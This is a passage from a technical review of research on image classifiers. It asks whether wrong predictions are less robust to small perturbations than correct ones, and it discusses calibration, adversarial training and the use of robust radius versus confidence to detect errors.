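| Confident error | 10 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.1 |
| Hesitant correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 1.0 |

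Judged by its probability gradient, the error is over forty times less sensitive, yet its label changes at a tenth of the distance.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, also object to gradients taken after softmax, because a confident mistake makes them misleadingly small. Across a set of convolutional networks, the correlation between the Jacobian norm and the test loss was 0.116 after softmax and 0.414 before it. But Novak and colleagues had found that the Jacobian norm predicted test performance less well before softmax than after it in fully connected networks. Both results compare whole networks, so they can't settle which gradient is better for comparing individual images. Forouzesh and colleagues also point out that dividing a network's outputs by a constant lowers both its loss and its sensitivity without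 changing its accuracy, so the scale of the logits may account for some of the correlation.

In the two-class case, matching pairs on confidence removes this ambiguity. The factor p(1 − p) is then the same for both predictions, so any difference between their probability gradients is a difference in logit steepness. If errors are steeper at the start, both kinds of gradient should be larger for the error in a typical pair. The plots against loss don't make this comparison because they put equally confident predictions far apart. With two classes, a correct prediction at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while an error at 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. Sorting the same images by confidence would bring them together.

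### A large margin on a steep slope

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a large margin puts no limit on steepness. Their proof builds a two-class classifier around a picture x₀. Let t be the distance moved from x₀ in some fixed direction. The two logits are

f₁ = A − nt and f₂ = 0

At x₀, t is zero, so the margin is A. Moving in the chosen direction reduces the margin by n per unit. A and n can be any positive numbers, so the margin can be arbitrarily large and the loss arbitrarily small while the slope is arbitrarily steep. For instance, with A = 10 and n = 10,000, the confidence is 0.99995, but the label changes at a distance of 0.001.

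This rules out any general guarantee that a confident prediction decays slowly. It doesn't show how often training produces such a classifier, because the logits in the proof are chosen by hand. It also doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions. The picture in the proof is classified correctly, but if its true label were the other class, the prediction would be an error with the same margin, slope and radius. When an error and a correct prediction are matched on confidence, the theorem therefore allows a robustness gap in either direction, or none.

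A large margin together with a steep slope isn't a sign of fragility, because rescaling the logits changes both without moving the decision boundary. The construction is useful because it allows the distance to the boundary, A/n, to be arbitrarily small at any level of confidence.

Asante and colleagues illustrate the idea with a "hidden cliff", a point that looks safe but lies near a sudden drop. Their proof does not contain one, because its classifier is linear. The slope is the same everywhere, so the logit gradient at x₀ would reveal it. A hidden cliff requires a nonlinear classifier, in which the margin starts to fall quickly only after the image has moved some distance.

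Asante and colleagues also report how much local sensitivity varies in networks they trained. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they made an altered copy using changes such as flips, shifted crops and erased patches, then divided the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. In the latest network they measured, the median ratio was 0.239, the 99th percentile was 0.693 and the maximum was 3.053. If steepness under attack varied as much, two predictions with equal margins could easily have radii that differ by a factor of three. But these alterations are large and don't target the predicted class, and they didn't compare correct and wrong predictions.

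### Fragile cues and leftover evidence

One possible reason that confidence falls more steeply on misclassified inputs is that wrong predictions rest on different evidence from correct ones. On this hypothesis, a wrong label often depends on a cue that a small perturbation can erase, while the input still contains sturdier evidence for the true class. Once the cue is gone, that evidence determines the prediction.

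Suppose a network has three detectors. Light colouring and pointed ears count towards "cat", and a dark nose counts towards "dog". A perturbation of size ε can change the colouring score by 150ε, because colour involves many pixels, but can change an ear or nose score by only 20ε. A detector that doesn't find its feature contributes zero, and the perturbation doesn't change that.

| Picture | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "dog" | Margin | Steepness | Label changes at |
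|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cat | 2.0 (ears) | 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.100 |
| Pale dog | 3.0 (colouring) | 1.0 (nose) | 2.0 | 170 | 0.012 |

The network labels both pictures "cat" with a confidence of 0.88, but changing the wrong label takes a perturbation less than an eighth as large as changing the correct one. The example only works if the network has detectors that switch on and off, because a purely linear classifier is equally steep for every picture.

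The gap also depends on errors using fragile cues more often than correct predictions do. A pale cat with hidden ears might get a margin of 2.0 from its colouring alone. With a steepness of 150, its label would change at 0.013, hardly later than the dog's. In this example, nearly all of the fragility comes from the cue rather than from the leftover evidence for "dog".

Bennette and colleagues designed their search around this hypothesis and looked for signs of it in the errors they found. They used LIME, a tool that estimates which patches of a picture matter most to a prediction. The first six dogs the search found among the images labelled as cats by the network had light fur or light backgrounds, and any patches LIME identified as important were also light. This is consistent with a network trained without pictures of black cats.

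They also ran LIME before and after the attack on one misclassified picture from each task. In the dog picture with the pale hand, the important patch moved from the hand to the dog's dark nose. For a woman labelled "male", it seemed to move from the missing fringe to the missing sideburns, and for a shoe labelled "not shoe", from the toe to the back. Each picture contained good evidence for the right answer. But these are three selected examples, interpreted after the fact. A fair test would also run LIME on correct predictions of equal confidence, and the person judging the cues would not know which predictions were right.

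Evidence that errors rest on misleading cues is easier to find than evidence that those cues are fragile. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) examines unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. In up to 60% of them, the texture was typical of the wrong class rather than the true one, and the paper attributes these mistakes to texture. However, a texture that covers a whole object could take a large perturbation to erase, so an error based on it could be very stable.

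The hypothesis predicts that if evidence for the correct label remains in a misclassified image, an attack that only pushes against the wrong label will usually change it to the correct one. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) formally defines "natural adversarial images" as misclassified images that an imperceptible change corrects, and *Facial Attributes* (2018) notes that ordinary attack methods can find them. Two-class tasks, including all three in the study of adversarial distances, can't test this prediction because there is only one other label to reach.

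The MNIST experiment by Flek and colleagues, in which about 80% of the errors changed to the right digit, comes closer because it has ten classes. A random choice among the other nine digits would be right only 11% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat because the true class is often the network's second choice, which attacks tend to reach first. If the true digit was the second choice in 80% of those errors, the attack added no information beyond the original logits.

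A stricter test would separate errors whose runner-up is the true class from those whose runner-up is another wrong class, then match the two groups on logit margin. If leftover evidence for the true class speeds up the label change, the label should change sooner when the true class is the runner-up. One could also continue the perturbation after the label changes. If the new label is correct and rests on robust evidence, it should be harder to change than the wrong label it replaced.

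Experiments on errors caused by attacks give the idea some support. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on attacked images. They took attacked pictures and added a second perturbation that raised the loss for all classes at once. They reasoned that this kind of training flattens the network's response for the true class but leaves the false classes steep, so the second perturbation should weaken the false label first. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, it increased accuracy under a standard group of four attacks from 66.16% to 72.66%.

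In the pictures that this method corrected, the false class was generally steeper than the true one, while in the few that it made wrong, the true class was generally steeper. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting pictures by whether the method worked is likely to produce this pattern even if the typical error isn't steep. On a network with ordinary training, the method did barely better than random noise under the same attacks (1.25% against 1.20%), so the difference in steepness may come from the special training.

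The results on clean pictures matter more here, because all the errors there are natural. Accuracy on clean pictures fell in seven of the eight specially trained networks in Wu and colleagues' main results, although one might expect the second perturbation to correct many natural errors if they had the same weakness. In the strongest network, accuracy fell from 91.10% to 90.62%, or 48 more errors among 10,000 pictures. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since correct predictions outnumbered errors by ten to one. The method could have corrected no errors and spoiled 48 correct predictions, or corrected 300 and spoiled 348. Separate counts of corrected and spoiled predictions on clean pictures would show which happened.

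When a wrong and a correct prediction have the same confidence, the fragile-cue hypothesis predicts that confidence falls more steeply for the wrong one if it relies on a weaker cue. This gap should shrink or disappear when both rely on the same cue. Errors should also be more stable when the true object is hidden or barely visible than when it is easy to see.

### Hard and atypical examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that images that are hard for networks to learn may contain no robust features. They measure a training image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies it during training.

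Part of their theory is a version of the distance argument. In a simple linear model, they define hard images as those close to the decision boundary and prove that an attack widens the gap between the training signals from hard and easy images. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 1, an easy one has a margin of 5, and the attack lowers both by 0.5. The probability not assigned to the true class, which drives the training signal, rises from 0.27 to 0.38 for the hard image but only from 0.007 to 0.011 for the easy one. This result depends on the images having different margins, so it predicts nothing for matched pairs.

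Their second model, which is about features, does make a prediction. A normal image has one robust feature, which points to the right label strongly enough to survive an attack, and many non-robust features, each of which points to it so weakly that an attack can reverse it. Instead of the robust feature, a hard image has what they call a memorisation feature, a detail that ties this particular image to its label during training. On new images, that detail is only as reliable as a non-robust feature.

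Suppose, for example, that a robust feature has an average of 1 in the direction of the true label and a standard deviation of 1, and that 100 independent non-robust features each have an average of 0.1 and the same standard deviation. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 84% of the time. A classifier that adds up the 100 non-robust features is equally accurate, because their sum has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Now let an attack shift every feature by 0.5 against the true label. The first classifier is still right 69% of the time, but the average of the sum drops to −40, so the second is almost always wrong.

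Both classifiers can also be equally confident about a picture. If each converts its evidence into log-odds correctly, each unit of perturbation lowers the log-odds by 2 for the classifier that uses the robust feature and by 20 for the one that combines the weak features. At equal confidence, a prediction based on the weak features therefore flips at a tenth of the distance.

Lee and colleagues tested the model with networks that trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Removing the 10,000 hardest or easiest of the 50,000 training images had these effects:

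| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on hard images improved accuracy on clean test images but reduced it under attack. The model predicts this trade-off because learning from hard images shifts weight away from the robust feature.

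They also trained networks on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest. With ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest, giving 77.60% accuracy on clean images compared with 78.46%. With training on attacked images, networks trained on the easiest images reached 39.56% accuracy under attack, while those trained on the hardest reached 8.68%, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. Hard images evidently contain patterns that carry over to new images, but few that survive an attack.

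In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest images and trained the network on attacked versions of the rest. Its accuracy under attack on the 5,000 was nearly 0%. When they included these images in training, accuracy on them reached up to 100%. They take this as a sign of memorisation, since easy images kept a good deal of their accuracy even when the network hadn't trained on them.

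The 0% score doesn't prove that wrong predictions are fragile, because the failures include images the network already misclassified before the attack. A network that made very stable wrong predictions on all 5,000 images would also score 0%.

Difficulty is also a property of the image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. A network sometimes gets a hard image right, and with no robust feature to rely on, that correct prediction should be as fragile as a wrong one of equal confidence. The model therefore predicts a robustness gap between matched pairs only because hard images are more common among the errors. Matching the pairs on difficulty as well as confidence should remove the gap. The fragile-cue hypothesis predicts that some of it would remain, at least where the misclassified image also contains robust evidence for the true class.

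Lee and colleagues point out that some images are hard because their labels are wrong. If a clear picture of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong, even though the image contains plenty of robust evidence for that answer. Such errors should be about as stable as correct predictions of the same confidence, so a test set with many wrong labels would make the robustness gap between misclassified and correctly classified inputs look smaller than it is.

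## Calibration and the effect of training on the gap

If errors are more common near the decision boundary, a well-calibrated network should be less confident there. Qin and colleagues expected real networks to be too confident in this region. Many networks are overconfident, so the excess should be largest where confidence ought to be low, on inputs that a small perturbation can relabel.

### Calibration error from fragile to robust inputs

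Qin and colleagues tested this on three older networks, none trained on attacked images: a ResNet-29 with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet with 79.2% on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and a ResNet-101 with 77.7% on ImageNet. They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to estimate the robust radius of every clean test image under the L2 norm. They then sorted the images by radius into ten equal groups and compared the groups.

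Accuracy and confidence both rose with robustness on all three datasets. The rise in accuracy is another form of the robustness gap, since it means errors are more common among fragile inputs. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, usually by the most among fragile inputs. The expected calibration error was close to zero for robust inputs.

On ImageNet, the general trend held, but the least robust group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. One could check this by training the same network on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet and seeing whether the least robust group becomes overconfident.

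They also trained each network five times from different random starting points and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between runs. The variance was much higher for fragile inputs on all three datasets, so a network's confidence on a fragile input depends partly on randomness in training.

None of this establishes that a fragile prediction is less reliable than a robust one with the same confidence. Suppose a network is right on 98% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.99 and on 50% of those at 0.70, however robust they are. Fragile inputs include more of the second kind:

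| Group | Share at 0.99 | Share at 0.70 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 95% | 5% | 0.976 | 0.956 | 0.020 |
| Fragile | 20% | 80% | 0.758 | 0.596 | 0.162 |

The excess is eight times as large in the fragile group, even though robustness adds no information here once the confidence is known. Ruling out confidence as the whole explanation for such a difference requires comparing fragile and robust inputs at equal confidence. The search by Bennette and colleagues comes closer to that comparison.

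### Softer labels for fragile images

Qin and colleagues then used robustness to improve calibration, with a method that builds on label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the true class, which rewards ever higher confidence. Label smoothing takes a share λ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target for the true class becomes 1 − λ + λ/K. With λ = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others.

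Their method, AR-AdaLS (Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing), sets a separate λ for each of ten robustness groups. It divides both the training images and a held-out validation set into such groups. After each pass through the training images, it compares confidence with accuracy in every validation group and updates the target for the true class in the matching training group:

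new target = old target − η · (confidence − accuracy)

where η is a small constant. If a validation group has an average confidence of 0.85 but an accuracy of 0.65, and η is 0.1, the target drops by 0.02. Confidence itself would be a poor way to group the training images, because networks easily become almost 100% confident in all of them.

These are the expected calibration errors of a WideResNet on clean test images:

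| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing, fixed λ | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Label smoothing, one adaptive λ | 1.23% | 2.65% |
| AR-AdaLS, one adaptive λ per group | 0.64% | 2.27% |

The last two rows give the best test of whether robustness helps, because both methods adapt λ but only AR-AdaLS groups the images by robustness. Grouping halved the error on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the error by 0.38 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.31 points for the method without groups). Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, had a lower error on CIFAR-100, 1.69%, without using robustness.

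The benefit was larger on CIFAR-10 pictures degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions. A ResNet-29 had a calibration error of 16.7% on these pictures with ordinary training, 9.6% with one adaptive λ and 6.4% with AR-AdaLS. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the figures for a ResNet-101 were 10.7%, 8.0% and 6.9%. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks gave 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on ImageNet, so AR-AdaLS matched this simpler but more compute-intensive method only on CIFAR-10.

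Combining the two approaches worked best when Qin and colleagues set the targets from the averaged predictions of all five networks, which gave 4.4% and 4.0%. Averaging five networks trained separately with AR-AdaLS gave 5.5% and 5.1%, probably because averaging lowers confidence, so networks that are well calibrated individually can become underconfident as a group.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

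A network's calibration error can fall without its mistakes becoming easier to pick out. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with different amounts of ordinary label smoothing. The more smoothing they used, the worse confidence became at separating correct from wrong predictions, even when overall accuracy improved. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted predictions, the smoothed networks had to reject almost everything.

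Xia and colleagues trace this to the way training changes the logits. On average, smoothing adds a downward push on the highest logit of

λ(P − 1/K)

where P is the probability that the prediction is right. With λ = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.085 when P is 0.95 but only 0.02 when P is 0.3. Smoothing therefore holds back the predictions that are probably right more than those that are probably wrong, which brings their confidences closer together.

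AR-AdaLS might avoid some of this harm, since it tends to smooth the labels of fragile images most, and errors are more common among those images. But Qin and colleagues report AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, not for detecting errors. Temperature scaling neither causes this harm nor improves error detection. Kalita and Singh found an average AUROC of 0.876 for error detection both with and without it.

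### Adversarial and reversed training

Label smoothing changes the training labels, whereas adversarial training changes the images. For each training image, an attack looks for the perturbation within a limit ε that most increases the loss for the true label. The network then learns to give the perturbed image its true label:

minimise over the network's weights: max loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

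This penalises even correct predictions near the decision boundary. Yan and Weng also tried replacing the maximum with a minimum. The perturbation then moves each image towards its true class, so the network needs little correction if the perturbation can reach that class.

They trained a ResNet18 in each way, with an L-infinity ε of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The table gives median robust radii in units of 10⁻⁴ and the AUROC for detecting errors using the radius as the score.

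| Training | Correct | Wrong | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 6.8 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training made the median radius nearly four times as large for correct predictions and three times as large for wrong ones. Reversed training cut both medians to less than a third of their original size. Yet the AUROC hardly changed. Yan and Weng attribute this to both methods treating correct and wrong examples alike, so that the radii of the two groups rise or fall together.

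If training made the network four times less steep everywhere and left the margins alone, every radius would be about four times as large, but their order, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. Even a larger ratio between the medians doesn't guarantee better separation, as this made-up example with six predictions illustrates:

| | Correct | Wrong | Medians | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3, 8, 10 | 1, 2, 9 | 8 and 2 | 0.78 |
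| After training | 6, 32, 40 | 3, 5, 36 | 32 and 5 | 0.78 |

The ratio of the medians rises from 4 to 6.4. But the most robust error has a larger radius than two of the three correct predictions both before and after training, so the AUROC stays at 7/9. Training can improve the AUROC only by changing the order of the radii, for example by bringing that error closer to the boundary than the correct predictions.

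### Opposite training for correct and wrong examples

Yan and Weng designed radius-aware training (RAT) to do this. It applies the adversarial objective to training images that the network currently classifies correctly and the reversed objective to those it gets wrong, then adds the ordinary loss on the unperturbed images.

With two classes, the margin is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, so it is negative for misclassified inputs. Suppose a perturbation can change the margin by 1 in either direction.

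| Training image | Margin | Loss | Margin after perturbation | Loss after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, near the boundary | 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Wrong, near the boundary | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Wrong, far from the boundary | −3.0 | 3.05 | −2.0 | 2.13 |

The perturbation doubles the loss for the correct prediction, so training pushes that image further from the boundary. It halves the loss for the nearby error, so training does less to correct it. The distant error still has a large loss, so training still pushes the network to correct it. The method thus tolerates errors near the boundary but not confident errors far from it, which a small radius can't reveal.

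On CIFAR-10, Yan and Weng trained a WideResNet with each method and again used the radius to detect errors. The AUROC was 0.926 with standard training, 0.955 with adversarial training, 0.950 with reversed training and 0.959 with RAT. RAT scored highest, but its lead of 0.004 over adversarial training was smaller than the standard deviation of adversarial training's results, which was 0.007. Most of the improvement over standard training evidently doesn't depend on treating correct and wrong examples differently.

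These results are also hard to reconcile with those on the ResNet18, where neither adversarial nor reversed training helped. Mixup may explain part of the difference, since Yan and Weng used it in their RAT training. On the same WideResNet, mixup without RAT raised the AUROC of ordinary confidence from 0.898 to 0.934. If the adversarial and reversed networks used mixup but the standard one didn't, mixup could explain some of their advantage.

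The radius lost its advantage on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 0.847 in a network trained with RAT, compared with 0.864 for plain confidence in a standard network. Yan and Weng's comparison of median radii doesn't include RAT, so it is unclear whether RAT moves errors closer to the boundary as intended. RAT also needs training errors, so it becomes almost the same as adversarial training once a network fits nearly all of its training images.

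Another study suggests that changing how training handles misclassified images can make a network less robust overall. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks. Attacking only the misclassified training images made training unstable and gave low accuracy under attack. Training was more stable when they attacked only the correctly classified images, but accuracy under attack was still lower than when they attacked every image. Their perturbation limit was 8/255, about 31 times the limit in RAT, so the loss of robustness may be much smaller there.

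Gui and colleagues also found that one-step training can suddenly collapse, leaving a network that resists one-step attacks but fails against multi-step ones. After the collapse, attacks on the true label turned most of the misclassified training images into correctly classified ones. A radius measured with a one-step attack would be unreliable in such a network. This may be a concern for RAT, because Yan and Weng used one-step attacks both to train the network and to measure its radii. However, a multi-step attack gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.965) on their WideResNet, so such a collapse doesn't explain their result.

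### Lower overconfidence in adversarially trained networks

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same designs. The paper defines overconfidence as average confidence in wrong predictions. By this measure, the adversarially trained networks were generally less overconfident on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even on clean images, and they were generally less confident in their correct predictions too.

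The reported calibration figures are harder to interpret. The average expected calibration error is given as 0.67 for the standard CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. But most of the standard networks were about 95% accurate and very confident, and a network that is right 95% of the time with a confidence near 1 has a calibration error of only about 0.05. The 0.67 figure is therefore either a different measure from the usual one or a mistake.

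Lower overconfidence does not imply a wider robustness gap, and Grabinski and colleagues did not measure radii. Temperature scaling, for example, can lower the confidence in errors without changing any radius. Adversarial training does change the radii, but it can do so without separating correctly classified and misclassified inputs any better, as happened with the ResNet18.

Lower overconfidence didn't make errors easier to detect on clean images, where confidence separated correct from wrong predictions about equally well with both kinds of training, averaged over all the networks. For one WideResNet design, the AUROC was 0.933 with standard training and 0.885 with adversarial training. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversarially trained network was less accurate (89.69% against 95.10%) and so had a different set of errors to detect. On images under attack, adversarial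 training had a clear advantage, with an AUROC of 0.964 against 0.278.

Newer tests suggest that the calibration benefit of adversarial training depends on the type of network. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) first repeated the comparison on a few ImageNet networks like those in the earlier study, and adversarial training again reduced the expected calibration error, from 0.272 to 0.088. In 11 more varied pairs, including transformers and modern convolutional networks, calibration error rose slightly with adversarial training, from 0.0056 to 0.0068 on a combined measure that isn't comparable with the earlier figures. The statistical evidence for this rise is weak. Across all 326 models in the study, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated.

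Adversarial training may also fail to correct the opposite problem, underconfidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) builds perturbations that lower a network's confidence in the correct label without changing its prediction. After a perturbation of size 0.03, for example, a picture of a Samoyed was still labelled correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence. The paper proposes training on such pictures together with ordinary adversarial ones.

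Networks can be trained for calibration and robustness together. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with a built-in cap L on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. If the logit margin is M, no perturbation with an L2 size below M/(√2·L) can change the label. Temperature scaling would leave this guaranteed radius unchanged, so *LiST* adjusts the cap during training instead. After each pass through the data, the method finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the cap gets tighter. Training runs that started from four different caps all settled on the same final value.

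A tighter cap generally makes a network more robust but less accurate. It applies equally to correctly classified and misclassified inputs, so there is no particular reason for it to widen the gap between them. The robustness results for this method can't show whether it does, because Chiron and colleagues set the guaranteed radius to zero for every misclassified image.

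## Whether stability detects errors better than confidence

Wrong predictions usually change label under smaller perturbations than correct ones, so stability can help predict which answers are wrong. Confidence can also help, and the classifier already computes it. Measuring stability is therefore worth the extra computation only if it detects errors better than confidence does, or if combining the two detects errors better than confidence alone.

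To find out whether a score adds information beyond confidence, one has to combine it with confidence or compare predictions whose confidence is equal. The score's own AUROC isn't enough. With two classes, for example, the logit margin ranks predictions in the same order as confidence, so if confidence has an AUROC of 0.90, the margin does too, but knowing both is no better than knowing one. Another score might have an AUROC of only 0.60 and still be useful if it flags errors that the model made with high confidence.

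If higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right, a score that detects errors better than confidence does on the same predictions must contain extra information. This is because no score computed from confidence alone can rank those predictions better than confidence does.

### Robust radius compared with confidence, ODIN and DOCTOR

Yan and Weng compared the robust radius with plain confidence and with two earlier methods, ODIN and DOCTOR, which use perturbations in a different way. Both methods nudge the picture before they score it:

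x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log C(x))

where C(x) is the score. This is a small step in the direction that raises the score, and the method then uses the score of the nudged picture. ODIN's score is the highest softmax probability after dividing the logits by a temperature, while DOCTOR uses a different summary of the class probabilities. Yan and Weng gave plain confidence the benefit of the same nudge.

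ODIN's nudge strengthens the predicted class, whereas the attack behind a decay curve weakens it, so ODIN and the robust radius treat steepness in opposite ways. Suppose two predictions in a two-class problem both have a margin of 2, but one has a steepness of 10 and the other 100. At a temperature of 1, a nudge of 0.001 raises their margins to 2.01 and 2.1, so ODIN ranks the steeper prediction as slightly more reliable. Their radii are 0.2 and 0.02, so the radius ranks the steeper prediction as much less reliable.

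Yan and Weng set aside 20% of the test pictures for tuning and repeated each comparison on three random splits. ODIN and DOCTOR each needed a search over 180 combinations of temperature and nudge size. The radius needed a search over only 15 temperatures. (Temperature doesn't move the decision boundary, but with more than two classes it changes how much weight the gradient gives to each competing class, and so the direction in which the estimator looks.)

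The table shows the AUROCs. The last two columns are for networks retrained with RAT, the method from the previous section that treats correctly classified and misclassified training images differently.

| Dataset and network | Confidence | ODIN | DOCTOR | Confidence, RAT | Radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
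| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

Comparing the last column with the first three mixes the effect of the score with the effect of retraining. The last two columns use the same networks, so comparing them is fairer. In that comparison, the radius detects errors better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet.

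The CIFAR-10 WideResNet is the only network in this table for which Yan and Weng also report the radius under standard training. There, the radius had an AUROC of 0.926, higher than both confidence and ODIN. But their main measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which plots the error rate among accepted predictions as a growing share is accepted, starting with the highest-scoring. A lower area is better, and errors near the top of the ranking increase it most because they count at almost every point on the curve. The radius had an AURC (multiplied by 1,000) of 4.08, slightly better than confidence at 4.43 but worse than ODIN at 3.48. So without retraining, the radius ranked correct predictions above errors more often than ODIN did, but probably left more errors among its highest-ranked predictions.

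The radius's advantage on CIFAR-10 can still matter in practice. To catch 95% of the retrained WideResNet's errors, a user would have to reject 33.8% of the correct predictions when ranking by confidence, but only 13.7% when ranking by radius. The network makes about 192 errors on 8,000 test pictures, so a user ranking by radius would catch 182 of them and reject about 1,070 correct predictions. On ImageNet, a user would have to reject more correct predictions when ranking by radius (53.1%) than by confidence (47.4%).

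Estimating stability needn't take much longer than computing confidence. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the fast linear estimator described earlier took only about 15% longer and detected errors almost as well as the slower search behind these figures.

Yan and Weng provide the most direct evidence that the radius adds information beyond confidence. They kept only predictions above a confidence threshold and raised the threshold step by step. Every score became worse at finding the remaining errors, but the radius's performance fell the least. They didn't combine the radius with confidence, which would have measured how much the radius adds.

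### Why stability can be redundant

Kalita and Singh work out when stability can't add anything. They start from the inequality in the section on distance to the decision boundary. If a change to the picture flips the label, the original margin was at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits.

Let a be the predicted class, m its margin, and z the logits before the change. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. The proof has four steps:

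1. If the label flips, some other class b has caught up, so z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.
2. Rearranging gives z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. The original lead over b was no bigger than the ground b gained.
3. The margin is the smallest lead over any rival, so m ≤ z_a − z_b, and therefore m ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.
4. For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), because the difference between the two sides is (u − v)². So Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ √2‖Δ‖.

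Hence the label can flip only if m ≤ √2‖Δ‖, where m is the margin and Δ is the change in the logits. For example, if the margin is 5 and the logits move by a length of 3, the label can't flip, because √2 × 3 is about 4.24, which is less than 5.

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and on how the logits move under perturbation. The unperturbed output already contains the margin, so a stability test can only add information about the movement. Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition holds when, among inputs with the same original logits, the logits of correctly classified and misclassified inputs move in the same way under perturbation. In that case, no score that combines stability with the logits can beat the best score computed from the logits alone.

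Stability can look useful when it is redundant. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a small margin and 900 with a large one. The perturbation flips 30% of the small-margin predictions, whether they are right or wrong, and none of the others.

| Margin | Correct | Wrong | Correct that flip | Wrong that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 | 18 | 12 |
| Large | 891 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 951 | 49 | 18 (1.9%) | 12 (24%) |

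Overall, wrong predictions flip about 13 times as often as correct ones. But among small-margin predictions, 60% of those that flip and 60% of those that don't are correct, so a flip adds no information about correctness once the margin is known.

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to set a threshold for the margin. They measure √2‖Δ‖ for 1,000 calibration images under several mild changes, keep the largest value for each image, and take the 951st smallest of these values as the threshold. If new images come from the same source, at most 5% of them will have a margin above the threshold and still get a different prediction under one of these changes. In 84 evaluations, an average of 23% of images had margins above the threshold, and almost none of their predictions changed. The networks had classified 98.9% of the images above the threshold correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest.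 So once the threshold is set, it is possible to identify predictions that are stable and usually correct without perturbing the new images.

### Consistency and confidence in 201 evaluations

The stability score that Kalita and Singh tested uses six copies of an image, each with one mild change: a rotation of two degrees, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur or JPEG compression. Half of the score is the share of copies that keep the original label. The other half is one minus the average change in the highest probability. If five of the six copies keep the label and the highest probability changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or 0.89.

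They compared this consistency score with confidence in 201 evaluations on natural photographs and retinal scans. Most of the models were "frozen" networks, which had learned their features from ImageNet and received only a new final layer for each task.

| Models | Evaluations | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
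| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 13 varied designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
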